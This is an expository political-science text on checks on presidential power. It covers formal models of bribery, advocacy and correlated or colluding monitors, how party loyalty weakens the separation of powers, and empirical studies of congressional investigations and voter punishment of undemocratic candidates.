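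A rich minority may then try to bribe the president, but it must first solve a collective action problem of its own, which it does with probability *q*. Without checks, it has nothing to offer him, because he already has the policy and private share he prefers. With checks, he has no private share, so even a modest bribe is attractive. If politicians care mainly about their own gains, the rich minority can get him to direct all redistribution to the rich for a bribe smaller than the private share he would have kept without checks.

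Suppose that taxes raise 100 and that a president without checks keeps 40. The poor are then sure of 60. With checks, they get 100 if the lobby fails to organise and nothing if it succeeds, for an average of 100 × (1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.2 the average is 80, and they should vote for checks. When *q* is 0.5 it is 50, and they should vote against them. In general, the poor do better without checks if

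*q* > *R* ÷ *T*

where *R* is what an unchecked president keeps and *T* is total tax revenue. Here the threshold is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. The rule is different if politicians care more about their own group, because the lobby then has to leave something for the poor.

If oil doubles tax revenue to 200 and the president still keeps 40, the formula gives a lower threshold of 0.2, so checks become harder to sustain. Better organisation can also hurt the rich. They gain as *q* rises, but once it passes the threshold, the majority removes the checks and the lobby loses its influence.

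Honest courts make checks on the president more attractive to voters. If judges who cannot be bribed detect and prevent a bribe with probability *s*, the chance of successful bribery falls from *q* to (1 − *s*) × *q*. When *q* and *s* are both 0.5, that chance is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.4, so voters keep the checks. Judges who take bribes give less protection, although the lobby then has to pay them as well as the president. The poor majority may therefore want a legislature that restrains the president only if there is also an honest court.

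Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to three countries whose voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president: Venezuela (72% in favour in 1999), Ecuador (64% in 2008) and Bolivia (61% in 2009). Earlier presidents in these countries had promised change and then abandoned it or failed to deliver it. Abdalá Bucaram won Ecuador's presidency in 1996 by promising redistribution but imposed austerity, and street protests forced him out within a year. When Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in 2007, he told its congress that his government was not for sale and alluded to a man with a bag of money for bribing politicians. In Bolivia, the share of people satisfied with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, as President Evo Morales gained power.

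These cases show that many voters associated the old institutions with a corrupt elite, but not that voters reasoned as they do in the model. Much of the evidence comes from speeches by presidents who wanted more power, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no president explicitly argues in them that checks make a president "cheaper to buy". Forteza and Pereyra (2017) offer another explanation, in which voters loosen checks that they believe are blocking necessary reforms. In that case, a legislature can be an obstacle even if nobody has bribed it. Better detection of bribery should increase support for checks if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, but should matter much less if voters just want faster reform.

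The model also covers only one term of office, so it leaves out the possibility that an unchecked president will use the new powers to avoid losing the next election. That would make removing checks far more harmful than a one-time loss of 40 units.

### Paying two sides to look for evidence

A body that can block an abuse must first find out about it. Persson and colleagues argue that separation of powers can also help voters draw out information that officials hold. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why rivals may gather evidence better than a neutral investigator.

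In a simple example, a legislature must decide whether to expand a weapons contract, cancel it or leave it unchanged. Someone has to search for reasons to expand it and, separately, for reasons to cancel it. Each search costs the searcher 1 unit and produces solid evidence a quarter of the time. If evidence turns up on only one side, the legislature follows it. If it turns up on both sides or neither, the contract stays unchanged. The legislature cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base payment only on the decision.

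A neutral investigator is expensive under these conditions. The legislature has to make the fee depend on a change to the contract, because a fee for leaving it alone would reward doing nothing. But the second search can cancel out the first, so one search leads to a change 25% of the time and two searches only 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The second search therefore adds only 12.5 percentage points to the investigator's chance of being paid. The fee has to be 8 to make that worth the extra cost of 1, so the legislature pays 3 on average (0.375 × 8) for searches that cost 2.

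Two advocates can do the same work for a total of 2. One receives a fee only if the legislature expands the contract, and the other only if the legislature cancels it. Each wins 18.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.75), so a fee of about 5.33 covers the cost of searching. The prospect of undermining evidence he has already found does not discourage either advocate, because undermining the other side is part of the job.

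The difference grows as evidence becomes easier to find. If each search succeeds half the time, a neutral investigator has a 50% chance of producing a change whether they search once or twice, so no fee would make the second search worthwhile. Each advocate would win a quarter of the time, so a fee of 4 would be enough.

Advocates may hide evidence that hurts their own side. If the advocate for expansion hides a report of serious defects, and the opponent would find it only a quarter of the time, it will stay hidden three-quarters of the time. The neutral investigator also has a reason to hide evidence, because the investigator's pay depends on the decision. An investigator who finds good evidence on both sides earns nothing by presenting all of it and 8 by suppressing half.

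Advocacy therefore works best when both sides can reach the same records and the decision-maker can verify what each side produces. A more recent article, *Partisan Advocates*, considers contracts that can also reward the information itself. It finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. Similarly, opposition legislators already want to embarrass the government, and voters may reward them for it. They have no such reason to publicise evidence that the government acted properly.

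### When two checkers miss the same abuse

A second checker adds little protection if it misses the same abuses as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss an abuse with probability *p*. If we score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, the product of their scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the probability that both miss.

If the misses are unrelated, that probability is simply *p* × *p*. If they are related, it also includes the covariance of the two scores, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Statisticians define correlation, *r*, as the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both scores. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the covariance is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), and

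probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.2, each checker catches 80% of abuses on its own. The value of having two then depends entirely on the correlation.

| Correlation of misses (*r*) | Probability that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

If the two checkers' misses are uncorrelated, the second checker cuts undetected abuses from 20 in 100 to 4. At a correlation of 0.5 it cuts them only to 12, and at 1 it makes no difference. A less accurate second checker can therefore be more useful. One that misses 40% of abuses, twice as many as the first, leaves only 8 in 100 undetected if its misses are unrelated to the first one's (0.2 × 0.4). The correlation can be negative if the checkers tend to miss different abuses. When each misses 20%, a correlation of −0.25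 means that no abuse escapes both. Rivals looking for opposite kinds of evidence may come closer to this than colleagues with the same training.

When either of two checkers can veto a policy, they block more sound policies if their errors are unrelated. If each blocks 10% of sound policies, together they block 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. Variety among checkers therefore protects the public best where abuses do much more harm than delays.

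Madison wanted officers who did not depend on another branch for their appointment or pay. Such officers can still make the same errors as each other. If a congressional committee and an outside auditor both rely on an agency's own spending reports, a false report can mislead them both.

### Failing to see and staying silent

Correlated error leaves an abuse unreported because both checkers fail to see it. Collusion has the same result, but because the checkers see the abuse and stay silent, or agree not to look.

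Observers can't tell from silence alone whether the checkers overlooked an abuse or agreed to ignore it. Suppose there are 100 abuses and two checkers who each independently overlook 20% of them. If the checkers agree to ignore 25 of the abuses, they will report none of those. They will both miss another 3 of the remaining 75 by accident, so 28 go unreported in total. Each checker will be silent about 40 abuses, 25 because of the agreement and 15 because it overlooks them.

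An outsider who mistook all this silence for honest error would estimate a miss rate of 0.4 and a joint miss rate of 0.28. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.5, even though the checkers' actual oversights are unrelated.

The two failures need different remedies. A different source of information, such as a whistleblower or an independent audit, can help checkers who have missed something, but not checkers who are determined to ignore what they learn. Rewarding the first to report can break up a bargain, because each side then gains by betraying the other, but people still can't report an abuse that their information doesn't reveal. Records of what each checker received can help show which remedy is needed, because a committee that had the incriminating document on file can't easily claim that it didn't know.

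The conflicting interests that helped the public so much in the budget example mainly protect against collusion. Two opponents can still believe the same false report. Their rivalry reduces correlated error only if it leads them to seek different evidence, which also takes money, staff and access. An official who would rather not find wrongdoing can avoid learning of it by never asking for the documents, and legislators have the strongest reason to do this when the likely culprit leads their own party.

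## How party loyalty joins separated branches

If legislators want the same policies as a president of their own party and depend on the same voters, they help themselves by protecting the president, even without a secret bargain. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, June 2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that competition between parties has largely replaced the rivalry between branches that Madison expected.

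### Two systems under one constitution

Levinson and Pildes argue that Congress and the president compete when different parties control them and mostly cooperate when one party controls both. The United States therefore has at least two systems of separated powers under the same constitutional text, one for divided government and one for unified government, and a single election can replace one with the other. The two systems are harder to tell apart when the parties are loose coalitions. When each party agrees internally and differs sharply from the other, unified government works much like rule by a parliamentary majority.

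Justice Robert Jackson had made a similar point in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman's fellow Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress but had neither approved the seizure nor stopped it. Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that party loyalties, "sometimes more binding than law", extend a president's control into the other branches, and that a president can often win as a political leader what he cannot command under the Constitution.

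Lawyers more often cite Jackson's opinion for its view that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. On Levinson and Pildes's account, that authorisation is less reassuring when the president's party controls Congress, because it may show only that the party agrees with its leader.

Party competition can supply the motive missing from Madison's account. An opposition party that exposes a president's misconduct may win the next election, so its leaders have a reason to organise the work and reward the members who do it. This raises *b*, a member's private reward for taking part, in the earlier formula for the collective action problem. Under unified government, the president's party leads Congress, and its leaders lower *b* because they would rather reward members who help the president.

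Members of Congress can resist a president of the other party without defending Congress itself. Most congressional Democrats opposed Donald Trump's use of emergency powers to pay for a border wall, then supported Joe Biden's attempt to cancel student debt without a new law. Most Republicans did the reverse. If members of either party had mainly wanted to protect Congress's control over spending, they would have objected both times.

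Parties have also changed how much presidents depend on Congress. Lowi (1997) recounts in *President v. Congress* that in the early nineteenth century, members of Congress nominated presidential candidates in party caucuses. If no candidate won a majority of the electors, the House chose the president. Presidents therefore depended on Congress, much as a prime minister depends on parliament. Around 1830, national party conventions took over nominations and electors began pledging themselves to a candidate in advance, which gave presidents a popular base of their own. Lowi concludes that parties, which Madison and most other founders distrusted, accidentally rescued the separation of powers.

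### What ties co-partisans to a president

Shared policy goals are the simplest tie between a president and members of Congress from the same party. Suppose current policy stands at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a president moves it to 75 without asking Congress. For a senator from the president's party who wants 70, policy was 20 points away and is now 5 points away. That senator will object only if he values Congress's authority more than the 15-point gain. For a senator in the same party who wants 45, policy goes from 5 points away to 30, so he has a reason to object even if he doesn't care about Congress's authority. Polarization removes senators of the second kind from the president's party, and so removes a check that didn't depend on institutional loyalty.

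Members of Congress also have an electoral stake in their party's president. New America's *America Is Now the Divided Republic the Framers Feared* argues that members of the president's party do well in elections when the president is popular, while members of the opposing party gain when the president fails. Members of the president's party can therefore lose their own seats if an investigation damages the president. This link was weaker when many people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's Senate candidate. In 2016, every Senate race went to the party whose presidential candidate carried the state. Lowi noted in the 1990s that members were raising a shrinking share of their campaign money in their own districts, which made them more dependent on the national donors and national opinion that also matter to presidents.

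A member of Congress with a safe seat may have more to fear from a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate, than from the general election. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters in a district support the member's party, but only 20 of those 60 vote in the primary. Then 11 of every 100 voters can end the member's career, and they are likely to be among the party's most committed supporters. In 2004, about 90% of Republicans approved of George W. Bush's performance, compared with about 15% of Democrats, so a Republican who attacked Bush would have offended nearly all the primary voters he needed. Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in 2021, four lost their primaries the next year and four didn't run again. Primary voters can also punish cooperation with the other party's president. Connecticut Democrats rejected Senator Joe Lieberman in 2006 after he supported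 Bush's war in Iraq, although he kept his seat by running as an independent.

Party leaders can spare members from having to choose. The majority party in the House picks the Speaker, who largely decides what comes to a vote. Suppose the president's party holds 220 seats and the opposition 215, and 20 of the 220 would vote with the opposition to limit the president. That makes a majority of 235. But the other 200 members of the president's party don't want the vote, and the Speaker needs their support to keep the job. So the Speaker doesn't hold the vote, and the majority against the president never appears in the record. Members who agree on policy are more willing to give a leader this much control, because they expect to like the results.

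Members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. Signing means defying the leadership in public, so few members of the majority do. In September 2025, four Republicans joined the Democrats in signing a petition for a bill to release the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender. Trump and the Speaker had resisted the release. After the petition got its 218th signature that November, Trump dropped his opposition, the House passed the bill 427–1, and he signed it. Nearly all of the Republicans who voted for the bill had declined to sign the petition.

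Finally, presidents have jobs to offer. The Constitution bars members of Congress from serving in the executive at the same time, but they can still hope to move there. Biden made Deb Haaland, a Democratic representative, his interior secretary, and Trump made Marco Rubio, a Republican senator, his secretary of state. Senators also want judges who share their views, and only the president can nominate them. Until 2013, any 41 senators could block most nominees by refusing to end debate, so a president usually needed some support from the other party. Democrats abolished that power for most posts in 2013, and Republicans abolished it for the Supreme Court in 2017. A president with a loyal Senate majority can now fill the courts and the departments without any opposition votes. Polarization makes this partnership more valuable because fewer nominees are acceptable to both parties.

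### Parties that disagreed with themselves

These ties were looser in the middle of the twentieth century, when Democratic majorities included both northern liberals and southern conservatives. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked for the power to appoint up to six extra Supreme Court justices. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but it sent his bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. In 1966 Lyndon Johnson's fellow Democrats controlled both chambers, but one of them, Senate Foreign Relations Committee chairman William Fulbright of Arkansas, held televised hearings that questioned Johnson's war in Vietnam.

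Southern Democrats could act this independently because they rarely faced serious Republican opponents, and because committee chairs held their posts by seniority, so neither the president nor the party's leaders could easily remove them. They were also secure because southern laws and practices kept most Black citizens from voting. For decades the same members used their committees to stop civil rights bills. Divisions within the party gave Congress more ways to resist a president, but some of that resistance protected racial injustice.

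Lowi traces the end of this arrangement to federal civil rights law and the growth of the welfare state, which broke the South's attachment to the Democratic Party. Conservative southerners gradually became Republicans, and liberal Republicans became rare in the North. Neither party gained the lasting national majority that political scientists had expected one of them to win. The parties sorted by ideology but stayed close enough in strength to divide the government between them. The seven Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee who voted to impeach Nixon belonged to the older kind of party, which was already breaking up.

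### When co-partisans break ranks

New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues for close to the strongest possible version of Levinson and Pildes's thesis. It contends that the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings into secret arms sales under Ronald Reagan would not have happened under unified government. In each case, Democrats in Congress were investigating a Republican administration.

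But Congress has sometimes restrained a president under unified government, even in the polarized period. In 2005 a Republican Senate voted 90–9 to ban cruel treatment of detainees, over the objections of Bush's White House. In 2009 a Democratic Senate voted 90–6 to deny Barack Obama the money to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay, although he had campaigned on closing it and many Democrats had endorsed the promise. In both cases the president's position was a political liability for his party. Revelations of abuse in American custody had embarrassed Republicans, and Obama's plan was unpopular.

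Ferejohn and Hills, in *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances*, accept that constitutional restraints work better under divided government, but suggest that members of the president's party may also use their checks when the president seems weak or incompetent or is close to leaving office. A shared electoral fate can divide a party as well as unite it, because members have reason to distance themselves from an unpopular president.

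Disagreements within a party matter even more when its majority is small. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson 2023) argues that scholars have focused so much on fights between the parties that they underestimate those inside them. Under unified government, internal divisions often stop Congress from passing the president's programme. In 2021, for example, the Senate was split 50–50, and opposition from a single Democrat, Joe Manchin, was enough to block Biden's main social spending bill.

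Members of Congress who break with the president's party have much less power over what a president does alone. The 2024 elections left Republicans with 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every member votes and the opposition is united, the number of Republicans who would have to defect depends heavily on what the defectors are trying to do.

| Task | House defectors (220–215) | Senate defectors (53–47) |
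|---|---|---|
| Defeat a bill that needs only a simple majority | 3 | 4 |
| Override the president's veto | 75 | 20 |

Three dissenters from the governing party in the House can kill a tax bill. Opponents need 75 to cancel an emergency declaration that the president is determined to keep, and that many will seldom defect unless the president has already lost the support of much of the party. Divisions inside the governing party are therefore better evidence of a check on legislation than of a check on executive abuse.

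Party leaders have also lost some of their ability to prevent defections. Pildes argues in *Romanticizing Democracy, Political Fragmentation, and the Decline of American Government* that power has moved from leaders to individual members and to organisations outside the parties. In 2023, eight House Republicans joined the Democrats to remove their own Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. But weaker leaders may leave members more dependent on the president if the members' supporters and donors admire the president more than the Speaker.

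### What an opposition majority does with its power

The same divisions weaken Congress under divided government. Elinson concludes that a fragmented majority is likely to struggle to limit even a president of the other party. Balkinization's *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) gives the example of House Democrats in 2019, whose disagreements delayed an impeachment inquiry into Trump for months and narrowed the eventual charges. Some Democrats from competitive districts feared that they would lose their seats over impeachment. A president who can exploit such differences may get his way even when the other party controls Congress.

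By contrast, if members of a united opposition benefit whenever the president fails, as New America argues, they have a motive to block good policies along with bad ones. Ferejohn and Hills add that legislators may use a check to bargain even when they have no constitutional objection. In 2011 House Republicans refused to raise the limit on federal borrowing until Obama agreed to spending cuts. The Treasury needed the increase to pay for spending that Congress had already approved, so the dispute did little to uncover or correct executive misconduct.

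Lowi thought that long periods of divided government had changed how the parties behaved. Neither party had full control in 24 of the 30 years from 1968 to 1998, including 16 of the last 18. Because each party could count on holding some part of the government, both came to act like established firms in a market with only two sellers. They avoided risks and had an interest in keeping new competitors out. Lowi claimed that, as a result, Congress and the president had produced almost no substantial new policy in 25 years, apart from cutbacks to existing programmes.

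Lowi overstates the deadlock under divided government. In 1990 a Democratic Congress and George H. W. Bush, a Republican president, enacted both the Americans with Disabilities Act and a major expansion of the Clean Air Act. Lowi also expected divided government to last, but Republicans and Democrats have each held unified control more than once since 2000. Still, his market comparison identifies a weakness in relying on parties as checks, because two parties can oppose each other in public while both protect an arrangement that keeps them in office.

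An opposition majority also faces a president whose powers earlier Congresses have expanded. A law passed in two years of unified government can shift authority to the executive for decades, because of what Ferejohn and Hills describe as a "one-way ratchet" that makes delegated power hard to recover. Suppose Congress lets an agency set a limit anywhere from 0 to 100. After an election, the deciding member of the House wants 40, the deciding member of the Senate wants 60, and the president wants 80. If the agency sets the limit at 60, the Senate has no reason to help the House take the power back. If a later Senate prefers 50, the agency can move to 50 and wait for a friendlier Congress. The president therefore keeps the power by compromising on policy, without needing the veto.

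### Whether voters can replace the checks

In *The Executive Unbound*, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of this picture but are not alarmed by it. They argue that Congress and the courts can no longer control the executive of a large modern state, particularly in emergencies, but that elections and public opinion still restrain presidents, who need the public's trust to be re-elected and to get things done. On this view, presidents also have good reason to build careful deliberation into their own administrations.

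Recent elections give the argument some support. The unified governments that began in 2003, 2009, 2017 and 2021 all ended at a midterm election, when voters gave at least one chamber to the other party. Voters do seem to react against a party that controls both the presidency and Congress, but they do it by electing an opposition to Congress, which is useful only if Congress still has effective powers.

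Ferejohn and Hills reply that elections are too crude and too infrequent to control a president by themselves. Voters have one vote every four years to judge thousands of decisions, most of which they never see. The president knows far more about those decisions than voters do, and can concentrate on whatever they will notice before the next election. Popular but unwise policies may win more votes than sound ones whose benefits are hard to see. A president in a second term cannot run again.

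Differences among voters weaken their control further. Ferejohn showed in a 1986 model that if voters' interests differ enough, they may have no control over an incumbent. For example, suppose a president needs the support of any two of three equal groups to be re-elected, and each group demands 10 units of benefit in return. The group left out gets nothing, so it offers its support for 9 instead. That leaves out one of the other groups, which then offers to accept 8. The bidding continues until the president can win by giving almost nothing to anyone.

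Ferejohn and Hills also object that Posner and Vermeule take an alert public for granted. Citizens have their own collective action problem, since learning what the executive is doing takes effort and one vote rarely decides anything. Congressional hearings and legal limits give opponents a platform, access to information and a definite violation to complain about. Without those institutions, public opinion may become too weak to check the executive in their place.

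Ferejohn and Hills also question whether advisers inside the executive could do the job. People in a hierarchy tend to filter out bad news before it reaches the top, and a president can appoint loyal advisers. Ferejohn and Hills prefer several monitors whose interests differ from the president's and who can obtain information, publicise it and impose some penalty. They name journalists, legislators and especially politicians who want the presidency. But they concede that Congress's power over money works best as a check when the president's party does not control Congress. Their defence of Congress therefore faces the problem Levinson and Pildes raise about unified government, when voters may have to provide much of the restraint after all.

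### How many voters abandon their own candidate

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether voters are willing to provide it. In their model, a voter cares about policy but also dislikes undemocratic conduct, whichever party is responsible. The voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

−*a* × (distance between the voter's and the candidate's policies)² − *d* × *M*

where *a* is the importance of policy, *d* is the importance of democratic conduct, and *M* is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for a democratic one.

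Suppose the weight on policy, *a*, is 8 and the penalty for undemocratic conduct, *d*, is 2. The undemocratic candidate stands at 0.2 on a left–right scale and the democratic one at −0.2. A voter at 0.3 is closer to the undemocratic candidate, whose policy advantage is worth 8 × (0.5² − 0.1²), or 1.92. This is slightly less than the penalty of 2, so the voter narrowly prefers the democratic candidate. If the candidates move apart to 0.4 and −0.4, the policy advantage rises to 8 × (0.7² − 0.1²), or 3.84, and the same voter supports the undemocratic candidate. The voter values democracy as much as before, but polarization means the voter must give up more on policy to defend it.

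To measure the trade-off, Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two hypothetical candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' age, sex, race, profession, experience, party and policies. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of the candidate's own party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or should rule by executive order if opposition legislators wouldn't cooperate. The wording was neutral, but the vast majority of respondents had recognised these practices as undemocratic in a separate survey one to three weeks earlier.

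Across all pairs of candidates, an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50.0% to 38.3%. The loss was only 3.5 points in pairs that combined parties and policies as real elections usually do. A loss of that size would defeat a candidate heading for 52% of the vote but not one heading for 55%. When punishing a candidate meant voting for the other party, only about 13.1% of respondents were willing to do it.

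Supporters of both parties punished the other party's violations more than their own party's, and the gap was about the same size for both. Respondents with little policy preference between the candidates punished undemocratic conduct most. Graham and Svolik calculated that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate made up entirely of such people, but only 3.0 in one made up of people with the strongest policy preferences. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no penalty.

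Respondents were also especially lenient towards candidates who wanted to expand executive power, which is the abuse that checks on a president are meant to prevent. They punished candidates more severely for attacks on the press and the rule of law, and more severely still for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes.

Survey respondents read a single line about each candidate's conduct, but in a real campaign, opponents and journalists might spend months explaining why it matters, and supporters would have months to excuse it. Graham and Svolik therefore looked at a special election for Montana's only House seat in 2017. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. Many Montanans had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes, precinct by precinct, with those cast the next day. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault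 only in politically moderate precincts. In heavily partisan ones, party loyalty prevailed, and Gianforte won the seat. A member of Congress from a heavily partisan area has little to fear from the general electorate for shielding a president, and may have more to fear from primary voters for refusing.

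## When Congress checks the president

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted major congressional investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990. He found that the number depended little on whether the president's party controlled Congress. Later researchers counted more hearings over longer periods, and most found a difference. Its size depends on what they counted and on how far apart the parties were at the time.

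### Counting investigations

As Kriner and Schickler (2014) explain in *Investigating the President*, Mayhew looked only for "publicity probes", which had to make the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. This excludes most of the inquiries that a friendly committee chair could quietly decline to open. A scandal that prominent may force Congress to act whichever party is in charge.

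LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* summarises a study in which David Parker and Matthew Dull counted 1,015 investigative hearings between 1947 and 2004 and measured each investigation's length in days and published pages. Investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, but only in the House. The Senate may have differed because senators rely more on cooperation from the other party, whereas a House majority can run its committees much as it likes. Popular presidents faced fewer investigations. Parker and Dull's related study of House committees, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, found that highly partisan committees investigated more, while committees that mainly hand out benefits to members' districts investigated less.

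Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler report in an article for Good Authority that Congress spent nearly 12,000 days on investigative hearings between 1898 and 2014. They divide the period into three eras. The parties were far apart from 1898 to 1936, but from 1937 to 1980 southern Democrats often allied with Republicans, which blurred the line between the parties. Since 1981 the parties have moved apart again.

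Congress investigated the president more under divided government in all three eras, but especially in the two polarized ones, when members of the president's party had almost no incentive to look for wrongdoing. In the middle era, Congress regularly investigated presidents under unified government too. Martin Dies and Howard Smith, both Democrats, led hostile inquiries into Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal agencies. More than three-quarters of the period Mayhew studied falls within this middle era, so his result may describe those decades better than Congress today.

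These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of divided government from the effect of an unpopular president, because a president in trouble is more likely to lose control of Congress and is also a more attractive target for investigation. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck, 2015) therefore uses the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 as a natural experiment, a real-world change that resembles one a researcher might have designed. The amendment transferred the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters, who had always elected the House.

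If members of Congress investigate an opposing president to win votes, divided government should have increased investigations by the House all along but by the Senate only after 1913. Lowande and Peck collected 353 investigations from 1789 to 1927 and estimated how much divided government changed the chance that a chamber would investigate a given department in a given year.

| Effect of an opposing president | Before direct election | After direct election |
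|---|---|---|
| Senate, all years | +1 point | +23 points |
| House, all years | +5 points | +26 points |
| Senate, from 1893 | −4 points | +23 points |
| House, from 1893 | +13 points | +26 points |

As predicted, the effect in the Senate grew from almost nothing, rising by 22 points over the whole period. But it also grew by 21 points in the House, where elections had not changed in this way. Lowande and Peck attribute this to how rarely either chamber investigated anything in the early years. When they start the comparison in 1893, the effect grows by 13 points in the House and 27 in the Senate. The 14-point difference is probably a fairer estimate of what direct election did.

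Even that estimate depends on very few cases. Between 1913 and 1926 a president faced an opposition Senate in only one Congress (1919–21), when Republicans had just won control from Woodrow Wilson's Democrats and the country was coming out of World War I. A simpler test, based on the number of investigations per year, found no clear change in the Senate. The published version of *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* extends the data to 1948 and reaches the same conclusion as the draft, but the extra years add only one more opposition Senate, which Harry Truman faced in 1947–48. The results fit the idea that voters give members a reason to investigate, but they support it less strongly than the study's design suggests.

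### Why a newly unified Congress gets busy

Congress also holds many oversight hearings when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, studied oversight hearings from 1947 to 2010, whether or not anyone had alleged misconduct. Each chamber held an average of about 292 days of these hearings a year. In the first two years after a president of its own party replaced one from the other party, a chamber held about 85 more days of hearings a year than it did later under unified government. This increase was statistically indistinguishable from the increase under divided government.

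MacDonald and McGrath think committees use these hearings to undo what the previous administration did. Under Ronald Reagan, for example, a new general counsel at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, sharply reduced enforcement without any change in the law. Democrats in Congress objected but could do little while Republicans ran the agency. Once Bill Clinton took office in 1993, they could press his appointees to reverse course without passing a bill.

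Two further results support this explanation. First, the burst was larger when the other party had held the presidency for longer. The model predicts about 450 days of House hearings a year after four years, and more than 625 after 12. Second, in separate data from 1999 to 2011, committees in a newly unified government concentrated on agencies that already shared their outlook, which were the most likely to cooperate. MacDonald and McGrath say they can't show whether the agencies then changed their policies.

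This finding contradicts Kriner and Schickler's less than it seems to, because the two teams counted different things. Kriner and Schickler found that, between 1953 and 2006, 3,507 hearings contained a specific allegation of executive misconduct and another 9,761 reviewed the executive's work without one. A Congress can therefore hold many oversight hearings while doing little to restrain the sitting president, and in a burst of the kind MacDonald and McGrath describe, it may even be helping the president.

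The change from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 offers a recent test, because Democrats controlled the House both before and after it. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) compared the two Congresses in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*.

| Oversight of the executive by the House | 2019–20, under Trump | 2021–22, under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 405 | 323 |
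| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of all committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Share of witnesses at these hearings who came from federal agencies | 43% | 51% |

The number of oversight letters fell by about two-thirds. The pandemic exaggerated that drop, because committees that could not meet in 2020 wrote letters instead. It also probably made the fall in hearings smaller than it would have been in normal times.

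Much of the remaining oversight was about the previous president. In 2021, a committee investigating the 6 January attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters sent more than 30% of the House's oversight letters, although it sent its first ones only in late August. The House's total oversight did not surge, but MacDonald and McGrath wouldn't have expected it to, since they found no clear burst when the other party had held the presidency for only four years.

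To investigate a president, committees need staff as well as a motive. Reynolds and Maehr cite research showing that committees hold more hearings under divided government, but not when they have few staff. An opposition party that wins a chamber after years of cuts to committee budgets may therefore investigate less than it would like.

### What investigations change

In *What can House Democrats accomplish with their new oversight and investigative powers?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Kriner and Schickler describe three ways a congressional investigation can matter. The first is by leading to a new law. They doubt that a Republican Congress would have imposed sanctions on Russia over Trump's objections in 2017 if its own intelligence committees had not been investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. The second is by drawing a concession from a president who wants to avoid something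 worse. In 1976, Gerald Ford issued an executive order banning political assassinations after the Church Committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. The third is by damaging the president's popularity, which makes it harder for the president to win support for anything else.

Kriner and Schickler measured the damage by comparing monthly hearings with presidential approval from 1953 to 2006. Low approval might cause investigations, rather than the other way round, so they used the number of days Congress was in session to isolate the effect of hearings. Days in session strongly affect how many hearings Congress can hold but, they assume, do not affect the president's popularity in any other way. That assumption is open to doubt, since members of Congress who are in Washington also criticise the president on the floor and fight over bills.

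By one estimate, 20 days of investigative hearings in a month lower a president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points compared with a month without any, about as much as a large fall in consumer confidence does. In the same model, 86% of a month's approval carries over to the next, so three such months in a row would lower approval by between 6 and 7 points. Hearings lowered approval about as much under unified government as under divided government. Routine oversight without an allegation of misconduct had no measurable effect.

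But the misconduct itself, rather than the hearings about it, may have hurt the president. To separate the two effects, Kriner and Schickler ran an experiment with 1,167 American adults in April 2011. Everyone read a mock news story about new greenhouse gas rules under Barack Obama. Some versions added that he was accused of abusing his regulatory powers, and the accuser differed between these versions.

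| Who made the accusation | Approved of Obama |
|---|---|
| No accusation in the story | 48% |
| "Some political observers" | 47% |
| A committee of the Republican House | about 42.5% |
| A committee of the Democratic Senate | 40% |

The accusation made almost no difference when it came from unnamed observers, but it did when it came from a committee. It appeared to hurt most when it came from Obama's own party, although the difference between the two committees was only borderline significant. The participants were volunteers from an online work site, with a median age of 28, and few were Republicans. They gave their opinions right after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would last.

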